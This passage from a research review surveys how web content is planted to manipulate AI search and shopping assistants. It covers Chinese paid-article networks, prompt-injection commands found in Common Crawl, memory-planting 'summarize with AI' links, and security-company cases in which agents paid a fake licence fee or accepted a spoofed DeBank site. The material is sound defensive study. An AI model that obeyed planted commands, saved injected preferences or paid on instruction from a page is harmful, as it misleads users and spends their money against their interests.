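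Live products rewrite the user's query, which helps keep out spam pages. When Chen and colleagues entered the rewritten queries into Google, 98.16% of them no longer brought up the spam page. The spammers had tuned their pages to exact words, so small changes to the query were enough to drop the pages from the results. Students' texts in the ranking contests had the same weakness, and a text that won for one wording of a query often lost for another.

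The 99.78% still overstates how well the products recognise spam. ChatGPT did not search for 75.8% of the terms, and in more than two thirds of those cases it had mistaken the bare search term for a statement. Not searching keeps out useful pages as well as spam. The comparison with Google is also uneven, because a spam page in fortieth place there counts as a success for the spammer, whereas an assistant may read only ten pages. An honest page in fortieth place would usually drop out too, but Chen and colleagues did not test honest pages from the same positions. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, are now old.

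Chen and colleagues then built 450 pages promoting invented brands. Fifty were plain, fifty used the most successful of the old techniques, and the rest used seven techniques adapted to AI search. The researchers asked each product to recommend something only from the domain hosting these pages, but ChatGPT and Gemini did not open them. On Perplexity, pages with shorter blocks of text made up 37.5% of the planted pages it cited, and pages stuffed with likely rewrites of the query made up 25%. If Perplexity had cited all nine kinds equally often, each would have made up about 11%. It cited none of the plain pages or the pages using the old technique.

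These percentages are shares of the successful pages, not success rates. Every candidate was a planted page, so the experiment can show which kinds of planted page did better than others, but not whether any would do better than a genuine page.

The spam study and the publishing experiments are compatible. Chen and colleagues found that most of the products favour well-known websites, and that ChatGPT cites them nearly 50% more often than Google does. This preference works against unknown spam sites but helps people who post on a well-known site that anyone can join. The spam pages also had to compete for popular or illegal search terms, while Liu and colleagues' most successful articles had no competing pages on their subject.

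### Why an invented subject is easy

Planted pages about an invented subject have no competition at any stage. In a keyword search, BM25 gives a made-up name a very high weight because it is extremely rare, and only the planted pages contain it. A reranker has no better page to put above them. The answering model has neither prior knowledge of the subject nor a second source to contradict them. This lack of competition is probably why Germain's page passed these stages within a day, even though it was on a personal website rather than a popular platform.

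The hot-dog championship is therefore a poor model for queries like "best kettle", but a better one for questions about things that are real but obscure. Someone who sees an advertisement for an unfamiliar clinic or food supplement may ask an assistant whether it is any good, and the seller may have written every page that mentions it. The user has supplied the rare name, as the researchers did in their tests, so the seller needs no trick to rank first.

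On contested topics, where many pages already compete, the live evidence is more limited and the effects are smaller. Liu and colleagues' articles on an existing debate appeared in roughly 5% of answers, compared with 39% for the invented concept. The invented product was also new, but the questions were about how it compared with other products, and its citation rate was only about 9%. Citation rates seem to depend on whether other pages can answer the question, not just on whether the subject is new. Liu and colleagues warn that the topics also differed in other ways, so they can't attribute the whole gap to competition.

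Plenty of competing content helps only if some of it is independent. Germain also found, according to Gizmodo, that answers about the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold retirement accounts came directly from press releases for the companies they recommended. Both markets are crowded and profitable, so an assistant can rely on sellers even when many other pages exist. Nobody compared the answers with and without the press releases, so it is unclear whether the releases changed the recommendations.

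Even when many pages compete to answer a broad question, few may address its narrower parts. An assistant that splits "best quiet kettle" into several searches may look up whether a particular model's hinge lasts and find only one page. A seller who could not rank for the main question might still supply the detail that decides the recommendation. None of the live trials tested this.

In the most direct test, researchers would promote a real but inferior product on a popular question and see whether the recommendation changed, but this would mislead real shoppers. For this reason, Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance and politics, Nestaas and colleagues restricted their searches, and the Cornell researchers altered search results privately instead of publishing anything. A safer version would need a willing seller. For example, a kettle maker could publish an accurate page containing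 one distinctive measurement. Researchers could record the assistants' recommendations for some weeks before and after publication, both for that kettle and for similar kettles whose makers had changed nothing.

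## Surveys of the open web

Surveys of the open web can show how much planted text exists and what real sellers do with it. Unlike live trials, they have to find text planted by other people, who often want it to go unnoticed, and they rarely show what an assistant would have answered without that text. The surveys of 2026 found many ordinary-looking promotional articles and comparatively few pages with commands addressed to AI systems.

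### Following a network from seller to answer

The fullest survey, *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), traced one commercial network in China from the accounts that post its articles to the AI answers that cite them. A client pays a GEO company, which writes articles recommending the client and posts them through accounts it controls. The survey covered three platforms where such accounts can post: Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles; Baijiahao, which belongs to Baidu; and 360kuai, which belongs to the search company Qihoo 360. Baidu and Qihoo 360 also run AI assistants.

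Each paid article looks ordinary by itself, and nobody publishes a list of the accounts that carry them. But a paid article has to name the client, so Tang and colleagues used client names to find the accounts. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company, which gave them two accounts known to have carried paid articles, and then repeated four steps.

1. A language model read the titles of an account's articles and proposed the names of possible clients.
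2. A second check kept only specific names that are rare in ordinary writing, which excluded famous brands.
3. The researchers searched the platform for each name and recorded every account that had used it in a title.
4. They accepted an account if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination. The signs were posting for two or more clients, sharing a title (or nearly the same title) with another account for the same client, and posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

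They then repeated the search from the accepted accounts until it turned up few new ones, which gave them 3,755 accounts. They collected the articles from 2,016 of these and excluded 31 genuine news outlets, leaving 1,985 accounts with about 733,000 articles. They classified 466,357 of the articles as paid promotion, which they call placements. Most of the rest were reposted news and company announcements, which make an account look like a publisher.

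Both totals are inferences, because only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title. For the others, the researchers relied on the format of the title, a text classifier or the account's history. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles, but two raters who both call most articles promotional will often agree by chance. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

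The test of the account rule is weaker still. An annotator read the complete article lists of 72 Bilibili accounts and judged that 65 belonged to the network. The rule accepted 60 of those 65 and 5 of the other 7, so 92.3% of the accounts it accepted were correct. Accepting all 72 would have given 90.3%. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how well the rule excludes ordinary accounts.

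They also missed some accounts. They estimate, based on how often different searches returned the same accounts, that they found about 66% of the accounts such searches could reach on Bilibili, 74% on Baijiahao and 90% on 360kuai. They therefore call their counts lower bounds, although wrongly accepted accounts would inflate the counts.

The evidence that the accounts work together is better. For the median lesser-known client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when an account posted about the client, other accounts did too, compared with 29.4% when the researchers shifted each account's posting weeks at random. Including accounts accepted only for same-day posting would have made the test partly circular, but the result held when the researchers dropped them. They also found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that shared at least five titles, and the second account in a pair typically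 posted its copy 32 minutes after the first.

Few people follow these accounts. The median account on Bilibili had 9 followers, and 68% of accounts outside the car industry had published a placement as their first article. Of the placements for lesser-known clients, 96% promoted ordinary goods and services, such as bicycles and liver tablets, whereas most earlier surveys of Chinese search spam had found mainly gambling, pornography and other illicit trades.

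The format of placements changed as Chinese assistants began to search the web. On the main Bilibili accounts, ranked lists and other buying guides grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Their titles repeat buyers' questions, which is relevance inflation. A ranking that puts the client first may also be false evidence, although a paid article can recommend a good product.

### Three levels of attribution

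In October 2026 the researchers asked nine assistants nine buyer questions, in most cases three times each. They based the questions on the titles of the network's articles. The researchers could retrieve 1,580 different pages that the answers cited, and they measured the network's share of these pages at three levels.

| Level | A page counts if | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | An account in the network wrote it | 4.5% |
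| Extended | It meets the strict test, its title matches a network article for the same client, or its byline names a network account | 7.2% |
| Broad | It meets the extended test, or it names the client anywhere | 20% |

Suppose a kettle maker is a client. The strict level includes an article that a network account posted on Baijiahao. The extended level also includes a copy on a news portal. The broad level adds every other page that mentions the kettle, including an independent review that advises against buying it.

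The strict level therefore misses copies on sites that the researchers did not search, and the broad level includes genuine coverage. A match at either level does not show that anybody paid for the page. Some matches at the lower levels were wrong, because the author was a real news outlet or a name matched by accident. Without those pages, the strict share falls to 3.9% and the extended share to 5.8%.

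Baidu's Wenxin had the highest shares, with 18% at the strict level, 22% at the extended level and 38% at the broad level, and it reached the network mainly through Baidu's own platform. None of the pages ChatGPT cited matched at the strict or extended level, but 16% matched at the broad level. Those matches could all be independent pages that happen to mention a client, so the evidence doesn't support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that every assistant they tested cites the network's articles.

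These figures cover only questions that the network was trying to win, so they are weak evidence about AI answers in general. The researchers tested older ChatGPT and Gemini models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) through programming interfaces, so people using the current apps may see different results. They could not test Doubao, the assistant that had cited the $14 posts, because it blocks access from outside mainland China.

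### Why the naming rates do not show an effect

A second test measured how often answers named the clients. It used one question for each of 14 clients with long-running campaigns and produced 334 usable answers from eight assistants. The client's name appeared in 52% of answers. For comparison, the researchers chose a leading non-client brand in each category, which was named in 68%.

The gap between 52% and 68% is uncertain because there were only 14 questions, and answers to the same question tend to be similar. The true difference could be anywhere from 37 points in the leaders' favour to 7 points in the clients' favour.

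The 52% rate, though it looks high for a small brand, doesn't show how much the articles helped, because nobody knows how often answers would have named the same clients without them. That rate could be 50%, if reviewers already liked these products, or it could be 2%, so the articles could have added 2 points or 50 and the survey results would be the same. The category leaders are a poor comparison because they are famous brands that differ from the clients in almost every way. Small brands that bought no articles would have been a better comparison, as would the same brands before their campaigns began.

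Some of the survey's results hint that cited pages influence answers. In the first test, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it, and 15% of the time otherwise. This could be because assistants repeat what they read. A simpler possible explanation is that popular products appear in both web pages and answers.

Other results count against a strong effect. Clients with more placements did not appear in more answers, either among the 14 or in a separate test of 40. The category mattered far more. In five categories, including exam preparation, between 79% and 100% of answers named the client, and in four others, including cat food, at most 17% did. The survey can't show whether a few articles in the right place are enough and the rest are wasted, or whether the articles often do nothing. The first explanation would agree with the publishing experiments,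 where the choice of site mattered more than the number of posts.

One campaign left a clearer trace. Over 27 months, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements for a bicycle maker. Many of the placements called it the "king" of a supposedly traditional hierarchy of brands. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs, and Gemini repeated it from one of the network's articles. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the bicycle maker's title to commercial promotion. The odd phrase works much like the markers in the publishing experiments, but nobody can say which page used the hierarchy first or which one supplied it to Wenxin.

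When the researchers asked the assistants whether a stock-advice firm was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned its regulatory penalty, even though the network had published articles defending the firm. When they asked which GEO companies are good, the assistants had less contrary information about the sellers to draw on, and 21 of 25 answers named a company that advertises through the network.

### Scans for hidden instructions

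The network's articles try to persuade, but other surveys have looked for pages that contain commands. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 archive from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected commands. It found 27,860 matches across 1.2 billion web addresses. More than half were harmless, including some from tutorials about prompt injection. Excluding these left 12,075 real commands on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

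Two services that scan internet-connected machines supplied further cases, bringing the total to 15,387. Only a minority of these cases promote anything. A command can have several purposes, so the rows in this table overlap.

| Purpose | Commands | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Keep personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
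| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve somebody's reputation or visibility | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secret information | 13 | 10 |

The 1,521 promotional commands include requests for recommendations, citations and good reviews, and 48 of them favour a job candidate. One website accounts for 541 of the commands, so there are far fewer sellers than commands. Almost all of the commands use task replacement.

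Many of these commands probably never reach a model. Over half of the 15,387 are in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page itself, so an assistant that reads only a page's text would not receive them. Commands were also rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, which AI search products tend to favour.

The scan could also miss planted content. It matched only known phrases, nearly all in English, and the Common Crawl archive has little from social media or sites that require a login. A site could also show the command only to AI agents and serve Common Crawl a clean page. A hidden claim without a command, such as an invented award, would not match any of the phrases.

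Khodayari and colleagues describe the commands as long-lived. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a command then. That figure covers only pages that still had a command in October 2025, so it leaves out pages whose owners had removed the command by that date. The commands looked less durable when the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026 and found that 34% of the commands placed in ordinary page elements were gone.

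They also tested whether models obey. They took 100 different commands and had 13 models summarize the pages that contained them, in four formats.

| Format | Model followed the command | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

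Plain text was the riskiest format, perhaps because it removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Small models followed 8.0% of the commands in plain text, and the other groups of models followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. The rates for HTML and full responses were low partly because some pages were too long for the model to process, so they don't necessarily show resistance. In six cases, a model pointed out the injected command but still followed it.

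These results do not give a success rate for promotion, because the 100 commands covered every purpose and Khodayari and colleagues do not report the promotional ones separately. In addition, the models' task was to summarize a page, with no competing candidates to rank.

Google published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers matched known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage was out of place, and reviewed the results by hand. They found site owners trying to make assistants promote their businesses, including one elaborate command that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. They gave no total, so their findings can't confirm or contradict the other count.

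The report's best-known figure is a 32% rise in malicious commands between November 2025 and February 2026. This figure doesn't cover promotional commands, because Google applied the label "malicious" to commands that try to steal data or destroy files and listed search promotion as a separate category. Without the underlying counts, readers also can't tell whether the rise represents thousands of new cases or a handful.

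### Links that plant a recommendation in memory

Microsoft (2026) described a method that puts the planted text directly into the visitor's request, so the assistant does not have to retrieve it as in the earlier cases. A company adds a button to its web page that offers to summarize the page with AI. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, which asks for the summary and also asks the assistant to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend in later conversations.

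If the assistant saves this, a click on a blog post in May can affect a purchase in July. The company's pages don't have to rank for the later question, because the preference is already in the assistant's memory. Defenses that separate instructions from web content may not help, because the request arrives as if the user had typed it and the saved entry looks like something the user wanted. Microsoft advises people to check their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognize.

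Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 differently worded requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All 31 were real businesses. Free tools for making such buttons were already available. The count does not measure how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the entry.

Here too, there is little evidence of success. Microsoft used a fictional website to show an entry appearing in an assistant's memory, but gave no success rate for the 50 real requests. It reported that results varied by assistant and over time, and that in several cases behaviour previously reported in its Copilot assistant no longer occurred. It also did not measure whether a saved entry changes later recommendations, which is the harm it warns about. A researcher could test this quite safely by asking the same shopping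 question from two accounts, one with the entry and one without.

### Cases from security companies

Security companies look for attacks on their customers, so they tend to find the more dangerous uses. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes a dozen cases. One was a fake betting site whose footer contained visible instructions for AI systems to recommend it as the only trustworthy source. Another was a scam advertisement with 24 attempts on one page to make an AI reviewer approve it. The advertisement, like the hidden text in papers and résumés, targets an automated judge.

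In Unit 42's data, manipulation of search results made up 8.1% of cases, and attempts to make a model produce irrelevant output made up 28.6%. The 8.1% is close to the 10% promotional share that Khodayari and colleagues found, although the two surveys used different categories and Unit 42 gives no total. The two surveys differ more on concealment. Visible text accounted for 37.8% of the delivery methods Unit 42 recorded, while Khodayari and colleagues found that at least 87% of their commands were invisible to people. Khodayari and colleagues searched headers and page code that most readers never open, which could explain part of the gap.

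As for success, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled an ad-checking system in actual use.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* examined two campaigns in July 2026 and tested the pages on 26 models in a closed environment. In the first, fake software documentation told coding agents to pay $3 for a licence, and four models paid. In the second, a site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, carried hidden text telling AI systems to rank the site as the official source.

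Whether the models accepted the fake DeBank site depended on which other pages they could read. No model accepted it when the real site was among the pages supplied. GPT-5.4 accepted it when other web pages were available but the real site was not, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page. This agrees with the trials on invented subjects, in which planted pages did well when nothing contradicted them. Keeping the genuine site in the results may therefore protect users better than any filter.

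Zscaler ran the agents itself with no real money at risk, so these results don't demonstrate the real-world impact it claims. The wallet in the first campaign had received payments, but these were larger than the page requested and may have come from earlier frauds. Zscaler also reports no comparison with the same pages without the hidden text, so the visible imitation of DeBank alone might have fooled the two models.

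The counts from these surveys do not add up to a total because they use different units and some overlap, since one fake running-shoe blog appears in both security companies' reports.

| Survey | Where it looked | What it found | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Three Chinese platforms | 466,357 inferred placements | Assistants cited the articles and named the clients, but the effect is unknown |
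| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses and two server-scanning services | 15,387 commands, 1,521 of them promotional | Up to 8% compliance in a summarizing test |
| Google | Monthly archives of the web | No total | Not tested |
| Microsoft | Links in email over 60 days | 50 requests from 31 companies | Varied by assistant, with no rate |
| Unit 42 | Its own security data | No total, 8.1% search manipulation | None confirmed for ad checkers |
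| Zscaler | Individual campaigns | Two campaigns | Two of 26 models accepted the fake site |

One network on three platforms published about 300 placements for every promotional command that the largest scan found. That ratio may be too high, because keyword searches miss many commands and the classifier may have mislabelled some honest articles as placements. But sellers have good reason to prefer articles, since planted evidence often worked on the newer search agents in laboratory tests and hidden commands almost never did.

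### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known argument about planted text concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian news stories in many languages. Because the sites attract few human readers, some researchers suspected that the stories were meant for AI systems. A model might absorb them during training, or an assistant might find them when it searches the web.

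In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Of 450 answers, 56 (12%) linked to the network's articles. Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published an academic audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in which four chatbots repeated false claims in only 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%.

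The choice of questions explains much of the gap. NewsGuard started from 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked about each in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Two thirds of its questions therefore pushed the chatbot towards the false answer. If a chatbot repeated false claims in 5% of its answers to neutral questions and 48% of its answers to the other two kinds, its overall rate would be (5 + 48 + 48) / 3, or about 34%, even though an ordinary user with a neutral question would rarely get a false answer.

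The two studies are much closer on links (12% and 8%) than on repeated claims (33% and 5%). The chatbots may have found the network's pages about equally often in both studies, with the wording of the question mainly affecting whether they repeated the claims. This is only a guess, because the studies used different chatbots at different times.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that references to the network reflect gaps in reliable information rather than successful manipulation. An assistant that searches for an obscure claim may find only the sites that made it up. This explains well when the sites appear, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. Someone who invents a story also creates a gap in reliable information about it, and the journalist who invented a hot-dog championship relied on that gap.

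Neither study estimates how often the public sees such claims. That would require a sample of questions people really ask, and few people ask about an obscure rumour before hearing it elsewhere.

### Rules and signs of their effect

Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* reports that in June 2026 Google began a spam update that enforces its existing policies. These include the rule against manipulating AI answers, which Google had made explicit in May. Google had not said how it would detect such manipulation, and it could use its automated system, manual reviews or a separate update.

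A planted recommendation on a forum is hard to tell from a real one. Honest publicity also looks similar, since businesses have always tried to get other sites to mention them, and Search Engine Journal points out that nobody outside Google knows how the company distinguishes publicity from manipulation. No published measurement shows whether Google's policy has reduced manipulation.

China's advertising law requires advertisements to be recognizable as advertisements, and a 2024 enforcement guide applies this to online articles that promote goods without a label. An unlabelled paid article therefore breaks the rules even if every word is true, and a regulator does not have to show that it misled a model. The regulator presumably does have to show that the article is an advertisement, which is easier for an authority that can inspect a GEO company's accounts than for researchers who can only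 observe posting patterns.

On 15 March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a generative engine optimisation (GEO) service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. The Cyberspace Administration of China announced a campaign against the misuse of AI on 30 April, and on 2 September it named malicious marketing through GEO as a form of data poisoning.

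Tang and colleagues found that the network they tracked responded to the broadcast mostly by changing the style of its titles. Titles that promised a ranking fell from 50% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall after the broadcast.

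The bicycle maker's campaign kept its rankings until the first days of September, then dropped nearly all of them at once. Some of the new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then gave the brand's "real" standing. The timing matches the regulator's September statement, but Tang and colleagues note that their data can't link the two or distinguish an attempt at evasion from a change in what clients wanted to buy.

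The researchers asked the assistants all of their questions in October, after the broadcast and both stages of the campaign. At least 18% of the pages Wenxin cited then still came from the network. Nobody had asked the same questions before March, so the share may have been higher at that time.

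## What a manipulated answer shows about a system's objective

The Chinese network's clients appeared in about half of the answers that researchers collected, but nobody could tell how often the network's articles were the reason. Evaluators have the same difficulty whenever an assistant seems to favour one option. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one brand of kettle, here called Norvale, for almost every request, even when a rival kettle would suit the request better. This could have at least four causes.

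- The operator has a commercial interest in Norvale and has built it into the system.
- The model learned to favour Norvale during training.
- The assistant is looking for the best kettle, as instructed, but has read false evidence about Norvale.
- Planted text has changed the objective, through criteria change or task replacement.

The remedy depends on whether the answer came from a fake review on the web, which retraining the model won't remove, or from a preference that the model learned in training.

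### One choice, several explanations

When an assistant recommends a kettle, its choice depends on how it rates each kettle's features and how much weight it gives each feature. The text it reads can change both the ratings and the weights. In this invented example, the shopper wants the quietest kettle. Norvale's kettle deserves 5 out of 10 for quietness and 9 for its range of lid colours, while a rival deserves 8 for quietness and 2 for lid colours.

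| What has happened | Norvale's score | Rival's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 8 | Rival |
| A fake review convinces the assistant that Norvale deserves 9 for quietness | 9 | 8 | Norvale |
| Planted text makes lid colours the only criterion | 9 | 2 | Norvale |
| A preference learned in training adds 4 points for the brand | 9 | 8 | Norvale |
| The operator's instructions add 4 points for the brand | 9 | 8 | Norvale |

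Statisticians call this an identification problem, because several explanations predict the same data. Watching the assistant choose Norvale a thousand more times would not help distinguish them, but changing its situation might. If the assistant received a noise test that it trusted, Norvale's score would fall to 5 in the fake-review case, and the rival would win. In the other three cases, the assistant would still choose Norvale.

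The causes can also combine. A model that already favours a brand may be more likely to treat a fake review of it as true, and removing either the preference or the review might then be enough to stop the model choosing that brand.

### What removing one page can show

An investigator could remove one suspicious page from the assistant's search results and ask the same question again. In this hypothetical example, the investigator thinks before the test that a learned preference is the most likely cause of the answer, and groups two other possible causes, false evidence and changed objectives, as planted text.

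| Cause | Probability before the test | Chance that the recommendation vanishes | Product | Probability if it vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned preference | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Operator's interest | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Planted text | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.34. The probability of planted text rises from 0.3 to 0.79 if the recommendation disappears and falls to about 0.05 if it stays.

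The 0.79 depends on a list of causes that leaves out honest pages. An accurate noise test that persuaded the assistant to choose Norvale would pass the removal test as easily as a fake review. If honest pages accounted for 0.2 of the original 0.3, the probability of planted text after the test would be 0.09 / 0.34, or 0.26.

The test can also mislead if the suspicious page is the only one that mentions Norvale, because even a model with a strong preference for the brand may need to find it in the search results before recommending it. If the chance of the recommendation vanishing were 0.8 under either explanation, learned preference or operator's interest, the probability of planted text would rise only to 0.33. Replacing the page with a plain list of the kettle's true specifications would be a better test, because the brand would still appear in the search results.

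Even a perfect removal test would not show whether the page gave the assistant a false belief or a new criterion. Telling these apart requires other changes, and this table shows how each change should affect a recommendation with a single cause.

| Change | Operator's interest | Learned preference | False evidence | Changed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the operator's instructions | Stops, if the interest was in the instructions | Stays | Stays | Stays |
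| Swap the brand names on all the pages | Stays with Norvale | Stays with Norvale | Moves to the other brand | Moves to the other brand |
| Supply trustworthy facts about both kettles | Stays | Stays | Stops | Stays |

Real results would be less tidy, partly because a model's answers vary from run to run. Researchers have still used changes of this kind to measure several of the causes separately.

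### Randomised shopping experiments

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and assigned labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random, so product quality could not explain a label's effect.

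They modelled the probability that an agent buys product j as

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

where Uⱼ adds up the effects of the product's position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself, and the sum covers all eight products. A label with an effect of β multiplies the odds of a purchase by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, the effect of "Overall Pick" was 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being bought would then have a 24.3% chance.

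| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

These effects describe part of each agent's effective objective, and they can be expressed as price differences. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label offset a 92% higher price, so the model would be about as likely to choose a £77 kettle with the label as the same kettle at £40 without it. Instructions to ignore position barely reduced its effect, so an agent can keep applying a criterion that its instructions forbid.

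The experiment provides less evidence about brands, because the constant for each product includes the effects of everything the researchers didn't vary. A high constant for Norvale could mean that the model favours the name or that the kettle is good. To tell which, the researchers would have to move the name to another kettle.

Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description, with instructions not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. One phone case gained 23.6 points, but three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference. A description can therefore change a model's choice without containing false claims or instructions. Model updates can also change choices. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from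 favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row, and sales shifted substantially between products. A sudden rise in a brand's recommendations may therefore come from a model update rather than an attack.

### Hiding and swapping the source

Learned preferences are easier to see in experiments that keep an item's content fixed and change its source. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 agent models that searched for products, hotels and academic papers. It compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in each position. All 12 models favoured Walmart's listings, but only two favoured Target's, although both are general retailers.

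The agent's site preferences were strong enough to override the request. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only the cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. The agent chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better item came from a disfavoured one, 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

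Items from favoured sites might still have been better in ways that the requirements did not cover. Song and colleagues therefore swapped the source information between matched items without changing the items' titles or content. In all three domains, every model chose the same item more often when it was attributed to a favoured source. For products, the difference ranged from 19 to 65 percentage points.

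They also showed how such a preference can arise without an attacker or a commercial interest. They trained three small models to pick the better of two products, and attached the name of one invented shop to the better product in 80% of the examples. When two products were equally good, the trained models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time, compared with about half the time when the names were balanced in training. The training rewarded only choosing the better product, but the models learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut.

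Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models matching content under different source names and found that several had strong preferences among the sources (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*). Some of these preferences look sensible. For example, models picked the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics but 51% of the time for groceries. A source name can be useful evidence about quality, so when swapping names changes a model's choice, the change doesn't show whether the name affected the model's beliefs or its criterion for choosing.

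Khan and colleagues also provide a real case of mistaken attribution. Earlier studies had found that models recommending news stories leaned to the left. Khan and colleagues tested models on real stories from left, right and centre, and found that the choices depended largely on the outlet rather than the story. Accounting for this substantially changed the conclusions about political bias, because a preference for certain outlets can look like a preference for their politics.

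When a planted post succeeds because it is on a website the assistant favours, both the post and the assistant's preference for that site cause the recommendation.

### Tracing an answer to the text behind it

Context attribution automates the removal test. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the text that supports a statement from the text that caused the model to write it. For example, an assistant could cite a laboratory's noise test for a claim that it took from a forum comment. ContextCite looks for the cause in three steps.

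1. It deletes random selections of sentences from the material that the model read.
2. After each deletion, it measures the probability p that the model would still write the original statement.
3. It fits the equation log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score.

The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 rounds of deletion were enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that high scores consistently identified text planted to control the answer.

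Later methods need less computation or handle longer material. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, developed a faster search for the responsible passages in long documents. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduced a method that learns to predict the effect of deletions from the model's attention weights, which record how strongly it draws on each earlier piece of text. The method did about as well as one that used many deletions, with less computation than one more run of the model. Measuring the effect of deleting each of n tokens normally takes n runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that, under an assumption about how smoothly the model responds to small changes, they can estimate every effect to within an error proportional to ε in a number of runs proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, however long the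 text is. They tested this on a small Llama model.

An accurate estimate of the effect of deleting each page alone can still miss an attack that uses several pages. Suppose three pages contain the same invented noise figure, and the assistant recommends Norvale with probability 0.9 if it reads any of them and 0.1 if it reads none. Deleting any one page changes nothing, so each page's measured effect is zero. Deleting pages at random works better. If each page has an even chance of deletion, the other two are both missing a quarter of the time, so each page gets an average effect of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. This is still much smaller than the 0.8 effect of the three pages together. This weakness matters because agreement among several planted sources was one of the more effective attacks on search agents.

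A low score can also mean that the model had already learned the page's contents in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four methods, including ContextCite and TracLLM, before and after training models on some of the facts in the supplied text. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the methods' rankings of the passages before and after training was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. None of the methods could separate what the model had learned in training from what it took from the supplied text. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers to detect which of the two sources an answer came from. When either source was sufficient to produce the answer, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the text. They were less accurate when the answer appeared word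 for word in an unrelated passage, as it could on a page stuffed with a brand name.

Even perfect attribution could show only that one sentence on a page caused the recommendation. A person would still have to determine whether the sentence was a command, a lie or an accurate measurement.

### When the operator has an interest

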